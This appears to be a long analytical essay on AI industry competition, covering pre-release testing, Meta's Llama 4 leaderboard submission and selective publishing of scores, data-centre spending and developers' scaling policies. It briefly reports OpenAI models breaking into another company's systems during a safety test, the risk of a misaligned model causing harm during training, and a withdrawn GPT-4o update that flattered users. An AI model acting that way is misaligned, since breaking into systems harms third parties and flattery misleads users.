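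Staged release can replace some testing when faults are visible and easy to undo. Bing's early users found the problem with long chats within days, and Microsoft dealt with it by shortening them. The harm was limited to a few disturbing conversations. Staged release is far less suitable for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a single user could cause a disaster. It also means that users do part of the testing, perhaps without knowing it.

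A developer could get better evidence on how testing time affects results by secretly planting known faults in a model, giving one group of testers a week and another two months, and comparing how many each group finds. It could also let an independent team keep testing a model for months after release and publish the serious problems that the original tests missed. If the longer searches rarely found anything new, the testers' complaints about time would be much less convincing. Neither experiment would show what a company does with the results. Bard's reviewers, for example, had delivered theirs before the launch.

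Companies could help with that by publishing the planned and actual length of each test, the version tested, and every case in which a result delayed a launch or changed a model. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though its models had already broken into another company's systems during a safety test.

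That break-in complicates the case for longer testing before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training. This would give testers more time without delaying the launch, but they would also work with a dangerous model for longer, so the company would have to secure its test systems first.

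## Meta's Llama 4 and the use of leaderboard scores

In April 2025 Meta advertised its new Llama 4 with a score from Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a website where the public compares AI models. The score belonged to a version that nobody could download. Similarly, OpenAI's testers complained that they had sometimes evaluated a different version of a model from the one the company released.

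### From votes to a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request and gets answers from two models, labeled A and B. The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names prevents a model from winning votes on its reputation.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site uses a Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two ratings determines how often one model should beat the other. Counting wins alone would overrate a model that met weak opponents. On the site's scale, which comes from chess, a model with a lead of D points wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). The site's software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, each gap is about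 100 points, so A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never met. A model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4% of votes.

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with expert ratings. They also describe a ranking rule that allows for error by moving a model down one place only for each rival whose whole margin of error lies above the model's own. A new model with few votes has a wide margin, so fewer rivals are clearly ahead of it, and the rule tends to rank it too high when its maker is announcing it.

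A high leaderboard rank is useful publicity because the voters are strangers who don't know whose product they are judging. It also reduces a complicated comparison to one number that investors and customers can repeat. Companies cite other rankings in the same way. In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a June 2026 talk, a co-founder of the testing company Artificial Analysis said that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all cited the company's results at launches over about three weeks.

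### The version Meta submitted

Meta released two open models on Saturday, April 5, 2025: the small Scout and the larger Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports near the beginning that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena. That put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta disclosed in small print that it had "optimized" this version "for conversationality".

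LMArena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, they also released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests and promised to rank the downloadable version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the submitted version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, that version fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd a week after the launch.

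The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly equal ratings. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the downloadable Maverick scored 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3 at 53. Maverick was also cheap, but it was weak on long documents. In a test of how well models follow long stories, it answered 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

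Meta's claim was literally true, and The Verge noted that Meta hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's rules. It was still misleading, since a developer who chose Maverick for its rank would have got a different version. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that Maverick's second place had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions.

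Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later gave a less favourable account as he left to start his own company. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had raised its scores by entering different models in different tests, as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports. LeCun was criticising Meta's management in the same interview, so he wasn't neutral, but the LMArena episode supports what he said about using different versions.

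Competition had given Meta a reason to impress people with Llama 4, because DeepSeek's open model had raised expectations for it. The Information reported that Meta had repeatedly postponed the launch because the model fell short of its internal goals, which suggests that Meta was willing to put quality ahead of schedule, at least for a while. Meta may still have rushed slightly at the end. Al-Dahle attributed the models' uneven performance to Meta having released them "as soon as they were ready", before the services that ran them had set them up properly.

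Meta's mistake seems to have done more damage inside the company than in the market. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). In June 2025 Meta invested about $15 billion in the data company Scale AI and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. Meta's next model, Muse Spark, came about a year after Llama 4. *Life After Llama* reports that it was closed and reached fourth place on Artificial Analysis's index.

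It is hard to say how much of this followed from the leaderboard. VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* attributes Zuckerberg's frustration to Llama's disappointing progress, which might have led to the same reorganisation even if Meta had submitted the right version. But the score clearly didn't protect the team from the model's shortcomings for long.

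### Twenty-seven private versions

Meta had tried other versions on the site besides the experimental Maverick. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found 27 private Meta versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard between January and March, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The site publishes a score only for a model that its maker releases, so a company could test many versions and reveal only the best result.

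Frequent testing also gives a company data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together received less than a third. When they trained a model on more of this data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that the test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

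Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap does not suggest a fault in the voting, but a company that could publish either score would choose the higher one.

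Suppose a company tests several equally good versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1400. With 2,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents, a score typically misses the true rating by about 8 points (one standard deviation). If the company tests one version, its average score is 1400. If it tests ten and publishes the highest score, the average published score is about 1412, and with 27 versions it is about 1416. A 16-point gain, made without improving the model, raises its expected share of votes against an equal rival only from 50% to 52.3%, but it can move the model up several places where ratings are close.

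Some of the gain is real if the versions differ. If their true ratings also vary by about 8 points, the best of 27 scores will be, on average, about 23 points above the mean. Half of that will be luck, and the other half will reflect voters' real preference for the chosen version. LMArena similarly argues that helping companies find their best models is good.

The part of a score that is due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive, but usually only after the launch announcement has had its effect. If the published version's score is 16 points too high by luck after 2,000 votes, the expected excess falls to 8 points at 4,000 total votes and to 4 points at 8,000.

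Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest much larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about their size, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's estimate seems reasonable for luck alone. Meta had submitted a different model from the one it released, and luck of this size can't explain most of Maverick's fall to 32nd.

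The operators also denied favouring large companies. They said their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that they had tested nine for Cohere in early 2025. They planned to mark retired models clearly, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in contests but the official list of retired models had only 47. If a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would treat the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes.

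That label would probably have applied to Maverick, but by the calculation above, half the boost from luck would remain after the label was removed. Singh and colleagues had proposed publishing every score and limiting the number of versions tested at a time, for example to three. The operators' plans included neither measure. Willison was disappointed by the operators' first reply because it didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of versions and publish only the best one.

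### Share prices after a launch

If investors reward a high rank, a company has a direct financial reason to inflate its own. There is little evidence on whether they do, and no study covered here measures how taking first place affects a developer's own share price.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices around the launches of two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The figures are changes in closing prices over a few days, not adjusted for movements in the wider market.

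| Company | Around DeepSeek R1 | Around Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |

R1 was cheap, and its launch made investors doubt future demand for chips. K3 cost nearly as much as the best closed models but displaced Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as the highest-scoring open model on Artificial Analysis's index. Zhipu then lost more than a third of its value. The war with Iran had flared up again and chip shares were falling for other reasons, so Taboga calls the figures descriptive. Those events don't explain why Zhipu fell so much further than Alibaba, which Taboga attributes to Alibaba having other businesses to rely on. Investors may also have reacted to a strong new competitor, as they would have without a published ranking.

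Studies of many launches average out some of these coincidences, but they measure different things. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, sorted companies by how closely their shares had followed growth in AI use, which they treated as exposure to AI. Around frontier releases, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9% and only weakly significant. This is a reaction to AI progress in general, and most of the companies use AI rather than develop it.

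Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, included leaderboard scores in a study of 47 AI model releases. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. These changes didn't differ meaningfully with a model's LMArena score or its distance from the leader. The results for technology shares were too noisy to support a conclusion.

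More data would help but will be slow to arrive. If unrelated news typically moves a share by 2% a day, a study would need about 125 changes in first place to have a good chance of detecting a 0.5% effect. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic was too until November 2026. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after the Bard demonstration in 2023, which shows how strongly investors can react to an AI launch, but they were reacting to an error and a weak presentation.

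### First place for twelve days

By 2026 companies were also competing for first place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines the results of about ten tests. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so the ranking doesn't depend on voters' preferences. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, 2026, when only selected users could try it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it took the lead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place about a week later, and Gemini 4 Neon entered in third on November 18.

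| Ranking | Leader | Took first place | Length of lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Google's Gemini (Exp 1114) | November 14, 2024 | 6 days |
| Chatbot Arena | OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o | November 20, 2024 | 1 day |
| Artificial Analysis | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28, 2026 | 12 days |
| Artificial Analysis | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 26 days by December 5, if nothing has passed it |

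Quick changes like those in 2026 had happened before. In 2024, Google regained first place the day after losing it. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that Google was testing several versions at once.

A lead on the index can also depend on how the tester marks the answers. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the AI model that grades some of its tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one Meta model gained 2.7 points. In 2025 Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 36 to 43 when Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A". *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis rescales the index whenever it revises the tests, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

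Even so, independent testing makes false claims harder to sustain. Outsiders had scores for the downloadable Maverick within two days of its launch, and LMArena ranked it within a week. Without these tests, Meta's score of 1417 could have gone unchallenged until enough customers were disappointed. The threat of a quick check probably also deters some exaggeration, though nobody can measure how much.

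Rankings may also speed up the race, but this is less certain. Anthropic can't have trained Fable 5.2 in response to Carbon, because 12 days is far too short. At most, Carbon's success could have affected the launch date, and no published document shows that it did. But a public ranking gives companies a reason to release small improvements, and a company with several versions nearly ready can do so quickly. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn.

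Accurate rankings can also make a race look closer than companies' own publicity does. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner takes the fewest precautions when everyone knows that the gap is small. Independent testing therefore probably both exposes misleading claims and makes companies hurry, but the evidence for the first effect is considerably better.

### Harms that don't affect the score

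The June 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's index contained no safety test, so a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network without losing points. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), half the weight went to office work, computer terminal tasks and customer service in banking, and most of the rest went to knowledge, science and long documents. The closest thing to a safety measure was a 4% weight for not making up facts.

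Votes also don't measure how an answer affects other people, because the voter sees only the two answers. A model that refuses a dangerous request may lose to one that complies. Voters can even reward behaviour that is bad for themselves. In the month Llama 4 launched, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, although it had looked good in user trials.

Meta put the LMArena score near the top of its Llama 4 announcement and its safeguards near the end. It described filters and testing the models with automated attacks, but gave no results from tests for dangerous abilities. The only figures in its discussion of safeguards and bias concerned political topics, including how much less often Llama 4 refused to discuss them. Meta may well have run such tests, and nothing suggests that it skipped them to improve its leaderboard rank, but publishing the results wouldn't have raised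 that rank.

Safeguards can lower a score, though not always by much. Anthropic reroutes some Claude Fable 5 requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 for safety reasons. Artificial Analysis found that this happened on 2% of the tasks in the index's most heavily weighted test. Fable easily kept first place. It led Opus by 180 points on that test, so if those tasks were typical, the safeguard lowered its score by about 4 points. A company would have more reason to weaken a safeguard if the contest were closer or if the safeguard interrupted a fifth of tasks.

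A public ranking for safety could give companies a reason to compete on precautions, but they could game that too. A company that ran 27 versions through a noisy safety test and published only the best score would overstate the model's safety, just as doing the same on a chatbot leaderboard would overstate its popularity with voters. The people harmed by an overrated safeguard may never have used the model, so they couldn't avoid the harm by switching to another one, as a customer with an overrated chatbot can.

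## The race to build data centres

A large data centre costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so building one is much stronger evidence that a company expects AI to be profitable than entering a model on a leaderboard, which costs very little. It may also push the company to sell sooner, because the company has to pay for the data centre whether or not it has revenue yet.

### Spending from 2023 to 2026

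Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power equipment. The biggest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft rent much of their computing to other businesses, including AI developers, while Meta builds mainly for its own products. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

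| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 53 | 84 | 135 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 92 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| All four | 155 | 251 | 416 | over 640 | 720–740 |

The company figures for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from growth rates in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Amazon's 2023 figure is the four-company total in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* minus the figures for the other three companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that spending by the four companies and Oracle grew by 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025.

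Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's total also includes trucks, warehouses and satellites, and its cloud business accounted for 72% of that total in 2025. Some of the growth comes from higher prices. In April 2026 Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to more expensive components, because demand for AI chips had tightened the supply of memory.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly", but the companies have not given investors dollar figures for that year. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars.

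Companies can't match a rival's data centres as quickly as they can match its chatbot. Amazon's cloud business and Meta both cut their capital spending in the year after ChatGPT came out, and Google took more than a year after its code red to speed up construction noticeably. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) attributes the slow response to scarce components and the long wait for permits, construction and grid connections.

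Rivals may still influence one another's plans. After Alphabet raised its 2026 plan in July, Mark Mahaney of the investment bank Evercore ISI wrote that Amazon and Microsoft had become more likely to follow (李, 2026, *继谷歌财报引发抛售潮后，亚马逊、Meta与微软本周将面临投资者的审慎评估*). Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion about a week later, but Microsoft didn't raise its own. Amazon's increase is weak evidence of a response to Alphabet, because several analysts had predicted it earlier that month, citing memory prices and Amazon's own projects in AI, chips and satellites.

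### Promises for later years

The companies have also signed contracts that run far beyond 2026. In October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by the four and Oracle (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that haven't started, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The total includes some things that aren't data centres, such as Amazon's content deals, and each company reports its commitments differently.

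These commitments overlap with annual spending, so adding the two would count some purchases twice. Chips that a company orders in 2026 for delivery in 2028 are a commitment now and will become capital spending in 2028. Rent for a data centre may never appear as capital spending.

Alphabet has committed the most money. Its October quarterly report lists $924 billion of purchase commitments, up from $811 billion three months earlier, and $131 billion of data centre and energy leases that haven't begun (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment.

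Under accounting rules, a company generally doesn't record such a lease or order as a debt until the lease starts or the goods arrive. Its recorded debt can therefore leave out large commitments, such as Meta's for its Hyperion project in Louisiana. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal analysis, Meta agreed to rent the site for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20. If it leaves before the 20 years are up, it must make up bondholders' losses, which could be expensive. Meta considers that payment unlikely and records no debt for it.

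### Less cash and more debt

Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

Alphabet is still very profitable. In *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, Rijo (2026) reports that its operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash in the quarter, while its capital spending was $51.4 billion. Alphabet raised more than enough to cover the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares.

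Spending on data centres reduces profit more slowly than it reduces cash, because companies spread the cost of an asset over its useful life. Alphabet charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against its profit in that quarter. Most of the cost of what it is building now will therefore reduce its profits in later years, when it will need more revenue to offset that cost.

Borrowing has risen quickly. Alphabet's long-term debt reached about $98 billion in June 2026, more than four times its level a year earlier, according to Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*. Amazon's rose by 81% in the first quarter of 2026, to $119 billion. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, face more risk because they have no advertising or retail business to fall back on.

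### Why executives would rather build too much

In July 2024 an analyst asked Alphabet's executives whether they might be building too much. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", Fierce Network reported. He added that failing to invest "to be in the front" had a much bigger downside, according to NZ Herald. He also argued that the infrastructure would be useful for many years even if Alphabet had built too much.

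Executives were still making similar arguments in October 2026. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake (2026), in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity". He said that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity wasn't arriving that slowly.

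An example with invented numbers shows how a rival changes the decision. Suppose a company gains 300 from building data centres if AI pays off and loses 100 if it doesn't. If it holds back while a rival builds, it loses 400 when AI pays off, because its customers leave. If p is the probability that AI pays off, building is worth 300p − 100(1 − p), and holding back is worth −400p. Building is better whenever p is above 12.5%.

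Without a rival, holding back costs nothing and the threshold for building is 25%. Between 12.5% and 25%, a company with a rival builds even though it expects to lose money, because it expects to lose more by holding back. At 20%, for example, it loses 20 on average by building and 80 by holding back.

Two such companies would both do better if neither built than if both did. But suppose the 400 that one company loses goes to its rival. A company that builds alone then gains 700 if AI pays off, so at p = 20% building alone is worth 60 on average. Each company therefore has an incentive to break an agreement to hold back, and if both break it, each loses 20 on average.

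| If AI doesn't pay off | Threshold with a rival | Threshold without a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company loses 100 | 12.5% | 25% |
| The company finds other uses for the data centres and loses 50 | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| The company has borrowed heavily and loses 1,000 | 58.8% | 76.9% |

Pichai's point about useful infrastructure, in the second row, is weaker than it sounds, because about 65% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. Unlike a building, a server left idle for three years until demand catches up has lost half its useful life.

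The third row shows why an argument that suits Alphabet can be dangerous for a neocloud. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that railways and internet cables proved valuable in the end, but that "people take on too much debt" and many of the companies went out of business when demand came late. Lenders bear part of the loss when a company fails, so shareholders may accept worse odds than the table suggests.

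The executives' argument also sets no obvious limit on spending. It can justify $200 billion as well as $100 billion, because the executives compare building with not building and don't consider how much each extra data centre adds. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction and gave up several large leases. It also told investors that its spending would grow more slowly, but reversed that guidance a quarter later. Microsoft was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI at the time, which may explain the pause better than any doubt about AI. Two years later its cloud business was growing by 48% a year, so the pause doesn't seem to have made it fall behind.

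### Stargate and other signals

A company with little cash and no willing lenders can't sign $924 billion of purchase contracts, so contracts on that scale are a costly signal to rivals and investors that the buyer has money and intends to stay in the race. They are much weaker evidence of its technical position. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025, yet the first model it released after Llama 4 reached only fourth place on Artificial Analysis's index.

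A company that reserves a supplier's output years ahead also leaves less for its rivals, whatever they believe about its strength. Start-ups may then stay out of the market because they can't get chips or power at a reasonable price.

Investors no longer treat higher spending as good news in itself. According to 李, they welcomed it in earlier quarters as a sign of healthy demand. But Alphabet's shares fell 7% after it raised its spending plan in July 2026, and almost 13% on one day in October. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) calls the October fall the worst trading day in Alphabet's history. Alphabet had also missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, and its search business was slowing, so spending was only part of the reason. Still, the falls would have given a company that built data centres mainly to impress shareholders a reason to reconsider.

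Announcing a future spending total commits a company to far less than signing a contract does. In January 2025 OpenAI and partners including SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, and said they would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. R&D World's *Data Infrastructure* also lists a later announcement of five more sites, in which OpenAI described the project's scale as 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

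The first $100 billion was more than Alphabet spent in 2025. The Platformonomics blog was sceptical within weeks of the announcement, because even experienced companies need years to increase their spending that much. Oracle had little experience of building on this scale. Its capital spending over its entire history was roughly equal to the increase in Amazon's spending in 2025.

At an even pace, Stargate's partners would have spent about $235 billion by December 2026, more than Amazon plans to spend this year. Outsiders can't readily check whether they have spent that much. Unlike the four public companies, OpenAI doesn't publish its quarterly capital spending, and its partners' accounts mix Stargate with other projects. A finished data centre proves that part of the plan was real, but it isn't evidence for the full $500 billion.

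The big public companies have a better record of carrying out their annual plans. Alphabet first forecast that it would spend $75 billion in 2025 and later raised this to as much as $93 billion, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. It spent $91.5 billion. The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To meet their plans for the year, they would have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. Meta would need the largest increase, at least 41% over its third-quarter spending.

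Money already spent is the best evidence of how fast the race is moving. Contracts and one-year plans are somewhat weaker evidence, and a round total several years away is much weaker still. Rivals may nevertheless plan their own data centres around OpenAI's announced $500 billion, which could speed up construction even if OpenAI never spends the whole sum.

### From data-centre bills to release dates

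Large fixed costs don't automatically make a company hurry. In the earlier hospital example, releasing a month early brings in an extra $1 billion whether the company owes nothing or $10 billion for data centres. If the company can pay its bills either way, the debt gives it no additional reason to skip a test.

The debt matters when the company might not be able to pay. In the worked example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing raises profit by 10% a year and pacing raises it by 5%. After five years without a disaster, profit is 1.61 times its starting level if both companies race and 1.28 times if both pace. If a company has signed contracts that will cost it 1.5 times its starting profit by then, it can pay out of profit only if the race continues. An agreement to slow down that once looked attractive could bankrupt it.

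New data centres also make it more expensive to delay a model's release. A company short of chips can't serve many extra customers at launch, so it loses few sales by waiting a month. Once it has the capacity, it loses more sales with each month of waiting. It can reduce that loss by running older models on the chips or renting the chips out, although tenants would be harder to find if the whole industry slowed at once.

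Evidence that such pressure exists is easier to find than evidence that it has weakened safety. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying in December 2025 that competition between companies and with authoritarian countries created "a lot of pressure to push things". He was talking about the risk of overspending before revenue arrives, not about testing. Anthropic later told investors that it had to increase revenue quickly to meet its computing commitments, which is closer to showing a link between those commitments and the pace of sales.

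Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that developers must keep offering better models to justify their valuations, and must earn a profit on the more than $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend over five years. Critics told her that these incentives will always outweigh the case for slowing down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, describes employees at AI companies who keep asking themselves whether they should stop.

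None of these people identifies a test that a company shortened, or a launch it brought forward, because of data-centre costs. Financial pressure could plausibly lead to weaker precautions, but they assert this without evidence. A board paper that tied a launch date to the next lease payment, or a loan condition that required a certain level of sales, would be evidence comparable to the lower fairness score that a Google manager suggested in 2023.

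Mills also reports that some people in the industry and in government are more hopeful, because they expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to keep products safe. That threat works best on a company with plenty to lose, so heavy borrowing weakens it.

### Customers who are already waiting

A company might build as many data centres without a race if enough customers were waiting to use them. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

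On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, executives gave customer demand as a reason for the higher 2026 plan. They reported a cloud backlog of $240 billion, which is work customers had ordered but Alphabet hadn't yet delivered. Alphabet's total revenue backlog was $568 billion at the end of September. This demand would be a good commercial reason to build even if Alphabet had no competitors.

But some of these customers are in the race themselves. Alphabet counts Anthropic's orders for computing as customer demand, though part of that demand exists because Anthropic wants to train a better model than OpenAI's. If investors stopped funding that race, some of the backlog could disappear. Alphabet's backlog also includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. The published figures don't show how much of the rest of the demand would continue if the race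 ended.

More computing can also help safety. Outside testers complained in 2026 that caps on their use of models hindered their work, and large automated tests need many chips. The four companies' spending totals don't show how much computing goes to such work, and Google doesn't separate its spending on search, YouTube, cloud customers and AI training. Extra computing for safety may help less than expected, because the companies in Gan's model raced harder when safety research received a larger share.

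A data centre can serve existing models, train new ones or test them, so building one doesn't commit its owner to developing AI faster. Kokotajlo wants the leading companies to stop using their computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown but allow every data centre to stay in use. The companies would still have to earn enough from their existing models to cover their costs.

### Doing more with the same chips

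Better methods could make a lead in data centres less valuable. Meta told investors in October that its Muse AI is very expensive to run, but that it expects to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. A rival that learned the same methods and had a tenth of Meta's computing could serve as many people a year from now as Meta can today.

Meta would have those methods too, along with ten times as many chips. Companies also find many improvements by running experiments, which need computing power. Efficiency therefore weakens the link between spending and leadership mainly when good methods spread quickly or a small developer finds them first. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model raised that possibility in January 2025, but the four big spenders still increased capital spending by 66% that year.

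### If the revenue doesn't come

Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the most likely result of the AI boom is massive destruction of capital in the United States. He argues that cheap Chinese open models will turn AI into a commodity, leaving American companies unable to charge enough to recover what they have spent. Porat answered that demand is so strong that Alphabet is short of capacity. Her answer is convincing about 2026, but Wood's argument is about prices several years from now, when today's orders are working data centres.

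Bain & Co. estimated in 2025 that the build-out would require about $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030. By comparison, Google Cloud brings in about $124 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, not all of it from AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI says he is comfortable with his own company's plans, but he sees "unsustainable silliness" among new neoclouds that promise huge amounts of computing without the revenue or buyers to support it.

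A crash would probably slow the race by making capital scarce and driving some companies out, but safety could suffer in the short run. A developer that had counted on cheap capital might have to cut staff who bring in no revenue, including safety researchers, and release whatever it could sell. Alphabet could rely on advertising revenue while it waited for prices to recover, but OpenAI, whose operating loss exceeded its revenue in the third quarter, would have much less time.

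## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

A company with data centres to pay for has a reason to release a model before its safeguards are ready. Its safety policy should make that harder, because the company decides which abilities would be too dangerous to release without protection before it faces pressure to launch. But companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. OpenAI rewrote its policy in April 2025 and Anthropic did in February 2026, and each company's safety commitments now depend partly on what its competitors do.

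### From a threshold to a pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version before the big revision. It set capability thresholds, tests for them, and safeguards required once a model reached them. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

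Anthropic had to run a full set of tests on a model when its "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing, was four times that of the last fully tested model. Six months of smaller improvements also triggered the tests. The testers used versions without the usual safety training, since a thief or a determined user might get around it. If the company couldn't show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

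A model over the weapons threshold needed safeguards against persistent attempts at misuse. It also needed enough security to stop most attackers from stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), though not necessarily a state that had singled out Anthropic. If these protections weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary ones that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the weights weren't secure, delete them. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the security was good enough. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to need these last steps.

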